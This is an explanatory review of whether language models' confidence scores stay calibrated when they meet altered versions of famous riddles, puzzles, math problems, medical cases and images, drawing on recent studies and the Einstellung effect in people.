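# Language Model Confidence on Inputs That Look Familiar but Differ in a Detail

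## Confidence, calibration and familiar-looking inputs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Along with the model's answer, a developer can usually get its confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. Some systems act on this number without checking with a person. When a problem looks like a famous one but differs in a detail, language models are known to sometimes give the famous problem's answer anyway. Anyone relying on the confidence number needs to know whether it drops when this happens.

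In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If one word is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs these two versions to test accuracy but not confidence. The Friday version is an *original problem*, which is a problem that is common in training data, such as a famous riddle or a textbook case. The Monday version is an *altered problem*, a close copy with a detail changed so that the correct answer changes. A version in which the cowboy arrives and leaves on Tuesday is only a variant of the original, because the trick still works (the horse is now called Tuesday).

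Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction more generally. Under an *invariance*, a change to the input should not change the answer, while under an *equivariance*, it should change the answer in a matching way. Altered problems test equivariance. Reading a single answer on its own will often not reveal a failure, because a sentence such as "Friday is the horse" reads well even when it answers the wrong riddle.

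*Familiarity* is how closely an input, or the link between an input and an answer, matches patterns common in training data. The Monday riddle's wording is familiar because all but one of its words come from the original. The link from cowboys, Fridays and three-day stays to a horse is also familiar, but it leads to a wrong answer in the Monday version.

### Luchins's water jars

People do something similar. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which participants had to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the target is 100. You can fill B, then pour off A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Participants worked through several problems that this recipe, B − A − 2C, solved. Then they were given jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The recipe still works (39 − 15 − 3 −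 3 = 18), but so does 15 + 3. Participants who had practised the recipe tended to use it, while those who hadn't saw the shorter method. This is the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for attitude or set, in which a practised method blocks a simpler one. Luchins and Edith Luchins later described the danger as the point at which "the habit masters the individual", in a 1950 passage that Psychology Software Tools reproduces.

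The jar problem closest to an altered riddle is what Luchins called an extinction problem. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, gave participants a version in which the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 and the target is 6. The recipe yields 9, and only 14 − 8 gives the target.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, randomly assigned 81 students to between 0 and 40 practice problems, then counted how many used the short method on both of the next two problems, where either method worked. The share was 76% without practice, 22% after one practice problem and 7% after forty. In each group with ten practice problems or fewer, at least 89% still solved the extinction problem, but this fell to 75% after twenty and 43% after forty. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 14 students. Still,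 a little practice was enough to keep most students from using the better method, and it took much more to make many of them fail outright.

The effect has a similar limit in chess. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eye movements on positions that contained a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was decent, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. On an altered problem the familiar answer is always a blunder, so the human findings alone do not predict that models will give it. Applied to models, "Einstellung" describes only a resemblance in behaviour. The human findings are not evidence about the mechanism, because Luchins's participants picked up their habit in one sitting, whereas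 a model gets its habits from training text.

Crooks and McNeil recorded answers, methods and solving times, but not confidence. The closest evidence in this literature is people's reports about themselves. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) reports that many practised solvers declare a problem unsolvable when newcomers solve it quickly. It also describes an earlier study in which chess experts who had found the familiar solution said, sincerely but wrongly, that they were searching for a better one, while their eyes kept returning to the squares of the familiar one. With a language model, researchers can go beyond self-description, because there are several ways to get a number for its confidence.

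### Four sources of confidence

*Token probability.* A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just because it is long. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token for "true".

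To measure *stated confidence*, researchers ask the model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer, asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), and divides the score by 100 to get the confidence. Other methods use a single prompt to get both the answer and its probability.

*Sample consistency* measures confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The answers can differ when the model picks its tokens partly at random. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven answers out of ten agree, so confidence is 0.7.

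A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers its network produces while processing text, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. It is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Yang and colleagues apply their probe to the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. This takes less computation than generating one token.

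In practice, the choice of confidence method depends largely on access to the model. Of the 27 methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 require access to the model's internals, such as hidden layers or raw token scores. The other 11 work from the text alone, so a customer of a closed model can count on being able to use them.

The four sources can give different confidence scores, and a single source can give different scores for the same answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it when they read its token probability. The average was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. The proportion of correct answers was the same in both cases, so the score went from too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question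 set to too high in all 20. Readers therefore learn very little from a study that reports a model as "73% confident" without explaining how it got the number.

Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in a given answer from confidence that the model can solve the question. If a model solves a question seven times in ten, the ideal confidence for the question is 0.7, but the ideal confidence for any one answer is 1 or 0, depending on whether that answer is right. Under either definition, agreement between samples is different from correctness. If all ten sampled answers to the Monday riddle are that Friday is the horse, the sample consistency is 1.0 and the accuracy is zero.

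### Ten invented answers

Suppose a model answers six original problems and four altered ones, with these results.

| Answer | Problem | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | original | 0.8 | yes |
| 3 | original | 0.8 | yes |
| 4 | original | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | original | 0.6 | yes |
| 6 | original | 0.6 | yes |
| 7 | altered | 0.8 | yes |
| 8 | altered | 0.8 | no |
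| 9 | altered | 0.6 | no |
| 10 | altered | 0.6 | no |

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Formally, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The table passes. Of the five answers at 0.8, four are right, and of the five at 0.6, three are.

The *overconfidence gap* is average confidence minus accuracy, here 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, a model that is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low can still have a gap of zero.

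*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, repairs that. It sorts answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|.$$

Both occupied bins in the table have a difference of zero, so ECE is 0.

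The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The ten answers give

$$\frac{4(0.2)^2 + 1(0.8)^2 + 3(0.4)^2 + 2(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.20.$$

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score into the squared calibration error plus the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence. The first model is perfectly calibrated, so its score of 0.20 comes entirely from that remaining variation. The Brier score is therefore not a direct measure of calibration. Another model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 and got nine out of ten right would have a better score, 0.13, even though its confidence would be off by 0.2.

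*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. For example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3, AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62.

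Confidence can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets seven answers in ten right and assigns each a confidence of 0.7 has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration can also differ when discrimination is similar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts by one model. The two rank the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

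Now split the ten invented answers by type of problem.

| | All ten | Six original | Four altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | −0.30 | +0.45 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | none (no wrong answers) | 0.83 |

The model is badly overconfident on altered problems and underconfident on originals, and the two errors cancel exactly within each bin. ECE cannot detect this on the full set because it averages within each bin before taking the absolute value. On altered problems, the model's confidence ranks its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but is on average 45 points too high, which AUROC does not measure. This AUROC rests on only three pairs, but a high AUROC can hide overconfidence in larger sets too. The good overall ECE also depends on the mix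 of problems. If the same model met only altered problems, its overconfidence gap would be 0.45.

Detommaso and colleagues make the same point with questions about US state capitals and requests for citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. A model can be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations and still be perfectly calibrated overall. Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires calibration at every confidence level within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user with a medical question, who could then trust the score on medical questions and not just on questions overall. Someone has to supply the groups, however. Detommaso and colleagues form theirs by clustering prompts on a numerical summary of their text, or by having the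 model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Clustering by similarity would probably put the two cowboy riddles in one group, although they are the pair that most needs separating.

Developers' technical reports offer little information even about overall calibration. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports for major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them.

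### The weak and the strong claim

The claim that familiar-looking inputs make a model overconfident has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that confidence is too high on altered problems, meaning that the overconfidence gap is above zero. The strong form is that this gap is larger on altered problems than on any other kind of input, including obscure facts, hard mathematics and questions without an answer.

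A drop in accuracy on altered problems does not show that a model is overconfident. If a model goes from 90% right on the originals to 50% right on altered copies, and its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it has got worse at the task but its confidence still matches its accuracy. Many studies of altered problems report only accuracy, so they leave open whether the model was overconfident.

Another difficulty with the strong form is that the gap may be largest on some questions only because they are the hardest. If a model had a confidence of 0.8 on everything, its gap on any group of questions would be 0.8 minus its accuracy, so the hardest questions would have the largest gap whether or not they looked familiar. To test whether familiarity adds to the gap, one has to compare the model's confidence on altered problems with its confidence on unfamiliar problems that it gets wrong equally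 often. The strong form is also much easier to refute than the weak form. Finding one other kind of input with a larger gap would refute the strong form for that model and that source of confidence, but would not affect the weak form.

The claim matters because of the *confidence gate*, a rule that lets a model's answer or action through when confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger checker, which is called *escalation*. The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. With a threshold of 0.7, five of the ten invented answers go through, a *coverage* of 50%. Four of the five are right, which matches their confidence of 0.8, so an auditor who looks only at the total finds no problem. The fifth, answer 8, is a *confident error*, a wrong answer whose confidence is above the threshold in use. Of the two altered problems that went through,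 the model got one wrong, while the reviewer had to check three originals that it got right. No threshold can separate answer 8 from the four right answers, because all five have the same confidence.

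## How models answer altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers have tested models on altered riddles, logic puzzles, mathematics problems, medical diagnosis problems and pictures. In all of these areas, models sometimes fail on altered problems after solving the originals, but how often varies widely. When a change to a mathematics problem leaves the old method valid, most models lose only a few points of accuracy or none, whereas on altered pictures average accuracy fell by more than eighty points. These results measure only accuracy, so they cannot establish even the weak claim. They do show how often models make errors that a confidence score would need to catch, and sometimes what kind of errors they are. The kind matters because sample consistency can expose errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a famous answer that the model gives every time.

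### Riddles with the trick taken out

Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One original is "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?", and the answer is a piano. In the altered version, the thing has keys and can open locks, so a locksmith or a keychain is a correct answer. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, in separate requests, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the 5,400 replies, and a person who independently marked 240 of them agreed with it closely. Excluding 87 replies that were blank or too ambiguous to classify, the models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered riddles.

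In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model used a trick or a non-literal reading when a literal one was enough. This category includes newly invented puns as well as the original riddle's answer, so the figure shows that models treated plain questions as riddles but does not measure how often they repeated the original answer.

The researchers also gave 100 adults six items each, on paper and without a time limit. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles (80.5% correct) than on the originals (50.5%), so the altered riddles are not hard in themselves. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether people resist a familiar answer, because the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who already knew the item. The remaining participants were more like Luchins's newcomers, who had never practised the recipe, whereas the models' training data probably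 included many of the originals.

To test how well each model knew the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of the words of each one and told it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and with a longer one, most of what remains is a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models scored at least 0.8 on the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. On some other riddles, no model scored that high.

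| Model | Originals recited nearly verbatim | Originals right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
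| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in the recitation score was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. For a model with a 50% chance on each, that would mean about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version. If well-remembered riddles were simply easier, models should have done better on both versions. The analysis also accounted for differences between riddles and between models. The result is still a correlation, but it is the study's best evidence that familiarity itself causes some of the errors on altered riddles.

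However, memorizing the riddles does not always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the originals, yet Gemini lost 10 points on the altered versions, the smallest drop among the nine models, while Claude lost 63. Fascendini and colleagues report that extended reasoning was off for every model, so it does not explain the difference. The cause is unknown. All nine models predate the study, which appeared in June 2026, and later models may do better or worse.

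The study did not record the models' confidence. The researchers ran each item ten times, which would have been enough to calculate sample consistency, but they used the repetitions only to measure accuracy.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that it is statistically sound for a model to guess that there is a trick if nearly every riddle-like question in its training text has one. They reply that the model has still failed to check what the question requires. This defence is stronger for confidence than for accuracy. Suppose 95 in 100 riddle-like questions are real riddles, the famous answer is right for each of those 95, and a model gives the famous answer to all 100 with a confidence of 0.95. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the mix, but all five of its errors are on altered problems, where its overconfidence gap is 0.95.

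### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the evidence conflicts on whether this is enough for them to notice a changed word.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. The leading models were close to perfect on the originals. According to three human graders, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 59.7% of the variants right, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, got 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 10 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8. The paper presents these pairs as comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models, but each pair consists of two different models, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap. The weaker model of a pair also solved some puzzles that the stronger one missed, including 25 that Claude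 3.5 Sonnet solved and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models "confidently reproduce memorized solutions", but they did not measure confidence, and the word describes only how the answers read. One of their puzzles is based on the riddle of a condemned man who must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. In the variant, the lions have gone only three days without food. One model still chose them, with the made-up explanation that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be a danger.

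Accuracy rose slightly, by 5 to 10 percentage points, when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five smaller open models to read the puzzle twice, avoid relying on memorised solutions and make no unstated assumptions. The best of the five reached 56%.

Models that can run with reasoning switched on or off allow a cleaner test of its effect. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces 164 altered items, 84 from mathematics and 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. One is the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which each pair of rabbits breeds every month once it is mature. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. With reasoning off, the model in the paper's example gives this answer. With reasoning on, it rejects the literal meaning as too trivial, interprets "permanently" as "temporarily", and produces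 the usual Fibonacci growth.

On the 80 puzzles, switching reasoning on lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 67.7% to 37.2%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 65.6%.

Jang and colleagues tested whether the models had missed the unusual condition or had recognized it and then departed from it. They had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each reply and judge whether the conditions appeared there. Qwen3-32B passed this check 96.3% of the time with reasoning on and 84.2% with it off. Among the replies that passed, 38.3% were correct with reasoning on, compared with 74.3% with it off. The check is loose, because a reply passes if any part of it resembles any step of the reference solution. But if its results are roughly right, most of Qwen's errors on these puzzles came after the model had recognized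 the condition.

The replies departed from the stated conditions in several recurring ways. Some went through one interpretation after another and rejected the plain one (Jang and colleagues call this *interpretation overload*). Others treated the user's wording as a typing or translation mistake (*input distrust*). When a prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous problem about moving discs between pegs, one model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Others used only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent (*partial instruction attention*).

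Limiting a model's reasoning can help it on altered problems but hurt it on the originals. On altered problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, limiting Qwen3-32B to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5%. On the original problems, the same limit lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 28.7%. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of problem the model will get before limiting its reasoning. More reasoning can also help on altered problems. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its accuracy on another set of altered mathematics problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%.

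They sampled each item in the main comparisons 16 times but reported only accuracy, with no measure of confidence.

### When the old method stops working

Tests of altered math problems in 2023 and 2024 mostly changed the numbers or names and left the solution method alone. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which models up to GPT-4 lost between 58% and 80% of their score when the numbers changed. For their own test, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a widely used collection of US competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students write two altered versions of each. Both versions have a new answer, but the original method still works after the *simple* change and fails after the *hard* one, which rewords the problem as little as possible. Scores fell much less on the simple changes than in the 2024 test. Of the 18 models,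 15 lost less than 6 points and a few gained, but all 18 lost accuracy on the hard changes.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Here is one of the problems with a hard change. In the original, ten people sit at a round table and a random draw picks three of them to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are

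$$\binom{10}{3} = 120$$

ways to pick three people, ignoring order. Three neighbours always have one person in the middle, and any of the ten can be that person, so ten of the 120 sets qualify. The probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the altered version, the three people give presentations in a particular order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that all three must therefore sit consecutively, and answered 1/12.

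The step it wrote down is true. The presenters do have to be in consecutive seats, and the probability of that is still 1/12. But it isn't enough. Suppose the draw picks Ann, Ben and Cat, who sit in that order. They could present in six orders:

- Ann, Ben, Cat: this works.
- Ann, Cat, Ben: Ann and Cat are not neighbours.
- Ben, Ann, Cat: Ann and Cat are not neighbours.
- Ben, Cat, Ann: Cat and Ann are not neighbours.
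- Cat, Ann, Ben: Cat and Ann are not neighbours.
- Cat, Ben, Ann: this works.

Ben has to go second, which happens in two orders out of six. The answer is

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{36}.$$

Counting ordered choices from the start gives the same result. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and that person's two neighbours can go first and third in two ways, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices qualify, and 20/720 = 1/36. The old method no longer applies because it counts sets of people, which have no order.

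When Huang and colleagues ran this problem 20 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right in 10 runs. Only three of its 10 mistakes came from falling back on the original problem in this way. Because the runs disagreed, sample consistency would have been a useful warning here, but Huang and colleagues did not calculate it or record confidence in any other form.

The drop on hard changes also overstates the effect of familiarity, because the students made the new problems harder as well as different. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's (eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five) to memorisation, meaning that the model had kept an old assumption or used an old technique without checking that it still fitted. The original problem's answer appeared in 15% of o1-mini's errors on hard changes and 8% of Claude's. In mathematics, models seem to carry over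 the old method more often than the old answer.

Huang and colleagues came close to varying familiarity directly in an additional experiment, where they put the original problem and its full solution in the prompt just before the altered one. On problems with hard changes, o1-mini solved 24 that it had previously missed and missed 24 that it had previously solved. GPT-4o gained 41 and lost 31. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the old solution misleading the model, but some of the gains and losses would probably have occurred anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. On average, the original solution also helped more than a random worked example from the same branch of mathematics. GPT-4o scored 43.0% with the original solution and 37.3% with the random example. Material that closely resembles a problem can thus supply mathematics that a model lacks on some problems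 and mislead it on others, and an average over both hides the harm.

### Diagnoses that should have changed

Two diseases may differ by only one or two findings, so patients with nearly the same story can need different diagnoses. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of such cases, covering 49 diseases. They started from DDXPlus, a dataset for testing automatic diagnosis, and kept cases in which the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. A language model turned each case into a first-person account by the patient, then replaced the findings that pointed to the correct disease with findings that pointed to the rival, leaving the rest unchanged.

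Their main measure, the *Bias Trap Rate*, counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly. Call this set of pairs $S$. For pair $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct diagnosis of the original case and $f(x_i')$ the model's diagnosis of the altered case. The rate is

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } S \text{ with } f(x_i') = y_i}{\text{number of pairs in } S}.$$

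The measure is the share of pairs in which the model repeats its original diagnosis after the evidence for it has been removed. It includes only pairs in which the first diagnosis was correct, which excludes cases where the model couldn't recognise the original disease at all.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. Its Bias Trap Rate, the share of those cases in which it repeated the old diagnosis after the case was altered, was 51.9%. Per 100 pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis in about 28, switched to the correct new one in 16, and named a third disease in ten. The rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ranged from 37% to 66% across the 17 existing systems that Chen and colleagues tested, which included models trained for medicine. Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that makes a model check the deciding evidence explicitly.

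Unlike the accuracy figures for riddles, this measure shows when a model repeats the original case's answer, and such repeats account for most of GPT-5's failures on the altered cases that the measure includes. It is less clear that familiarity is the cause. A model that ignored the deciding findings and always chose the same one of the two diseases would have a rate of 100%, because the measure counts only pairs in which the model got the original case right. The rate therefore shows that a model fails to respond to the changed findings, but not that the first diagnosis was the more common pattern in training text. The results for individual diseases give some support to familiarity as the cause, since the rates were high for conditions such as pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), whose symptoms overlap with those of much more common problems.

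Chen and colleagues also sorted reasoning models' errors by what went wrong. GPT-5 missed the deciding evidence in 35% of its errors, mentioned it but didn't analyse it enough in 43%, and explained it away in favour of its first diagnosis in 22%. Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the errors in which the model had acknowledged the evidence, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. If so, the model's reasoning included the finding that should have changed the diagnosis in nearly two thirds of the errors. This resembles the infertile rabbits case, where the model noted the condition and then gave reasons to disregard it.

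Chen and colleagues describe large models as "overconfident in initial intuitions", but their three measures count diagnoses and don't use confidence scores. The Bias Trap Rate would be the same whether a model repeated an old diagnosis with a confidence of 0.55 or 0.99.

### Chickens with three legs

The same thing happens when the familiar problem is a picture. In *VISION LANGUAGE MODELS ARE BIASED*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 images, most of them showing well-known things with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, or a chessboard with an extra row. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

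The models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar count. Accuracy was 2.1% for animals with an extra leg. The perfect score on the unaltered pictures doesn't prove that the models can count, because a model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without examining its legs. The fall from 100% to 17% therefore combines errors in counting with errors from answering without examining the altered detail.

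Several tests suggest that familiarity is a large part of the problem. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.1%, although it may also have made the object easier to see. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier reached 95.3% accuracy on leg counting, so the language model did receive information about the extra leg. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

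Vo and colleagues also tested images with no famous original. They drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.4% of the time and gave the number that fit the pattern 43.5% of the time. The pattern within a single image was enough to cause the error, without any match to a fact learned in training, so a check that only looks for famous problems would miss it.

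Vo and colleagues repeatedly call the models overconfident. One reason they give is that o4-mini, when given tools for cropping and zooming, used them on only 29.7% of the questions. Such low tool use might suggest confidence, but it isn't a confidence score, so it can't be compared with accuracy to measure overconfidence.

### Are the altered problems fair?

A critic could blame many of these errors on the people who wrote the questions. Removing a trick can leave a question with several good answers, or make it so odd that a sensible reader would assume it contains a mistake. In the altered riddles, the closing "How is that possible?" also suggests a puzzle where there is none.

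Fascendini and colleagues ran into the first of these problems while marking. They had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but some riddles had other valid answers, so their main results use a permissive scheme that accepts those too. In their cowboy riddle, the man arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The permissive scheme accepts the plain answer, and also the answer that the horse is called Sunday and the man left on the day Monday, so a model could repeat the famous trick on this riddle and still be marked correct. Even so, the models reached only 50.7% under the permissive scheme. All nine did worse on altered riddles than on the originals under both schemes.

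The human scores are evidence against much of the rest of the objection. People read the same altered riddles, with the same misleading endings, and got 80.5% right under the permissive scheme and 77.4% under the strict one. About a fifth of their answers were wrong, so the riddles themselves probably do cause some of the models' errors. But people still scored 30 points higher than the average model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86%, so a model can do as well as people on these riddles.

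Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of Chen and colleagues' medical pairs and found that 96.1% met all the criteria, including a correct diagnosis and minimal edits. The human check on the altered images was weaker. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the images are hard for people under time pressure.

The objection has more force against the logic puzzles. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they never collide, because they all walk the same way. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, the answer to the original puzzle, in which each ant picks a direction at random. One reply included a statement that the phrase was being read as "randomly pick a direction". Nobody can randomly pick from one option, so a careful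 person might well have corrected the sentence the same way.

Some of Jang and colleagues' answer keys are simply wrong, although a model and a person with mathematical expertise had both checked the items. Three of the six mathematics items that they print as samples have faulty keys. One is the equation

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2, \quad x \neq 1,$$

for which the key gives the solutions 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another item asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and $a$ to $f$ are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 1/84. The last asks for the least value of $a + b$ when $b$ can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. A model that reasons carefully enough to reject −1 would lose the mark. This makes the mathematics half of the set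 a poor basis for claiming that reasoning hurts, and leaves the puzzles as the better evidence.

Faulty items would do even more damage in a study that measured confidence. If a model answers "3" to that equation with a confidence of 0.99, it is right and its confidence is justified, but its answer would count as a confident error under the key. The ants item poses a different problem because the model's answer depends on a guess about what the writer meant, and high confidence in the arithmetic may not reflect its confidence in that guess.

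## How confident models are when they fall for the familiar pattern

Few studies that build questions to trigger a familiar answer also measure confidence in that answer. Those that do mostly find it too high. Some models put a probability of 0.9 or more on the familiar wrong answer, and others give a wrong answer nearly every time. These results support the weak claim for the questions and models tested, but they can't establish the strong claim, because none of the studies compares these questions with unfamiliar ones that models get wrong equally often. Strong reasoning models from 2025 onwards give the familiar wrong answer less often, but there is much less evidence on how confident they are when they do.

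### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test, only five of 53 models answered correctly in repeated trials.

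The car wash question is close to an everyday question with the opposite answer. If a coffee shop is 100 metres away, most people walk. The coffee shop question can serve as the original problem and the car wash question as the altered one. Neither is as famous as a classic riddle, but the association between short distances and walking is very familiar.

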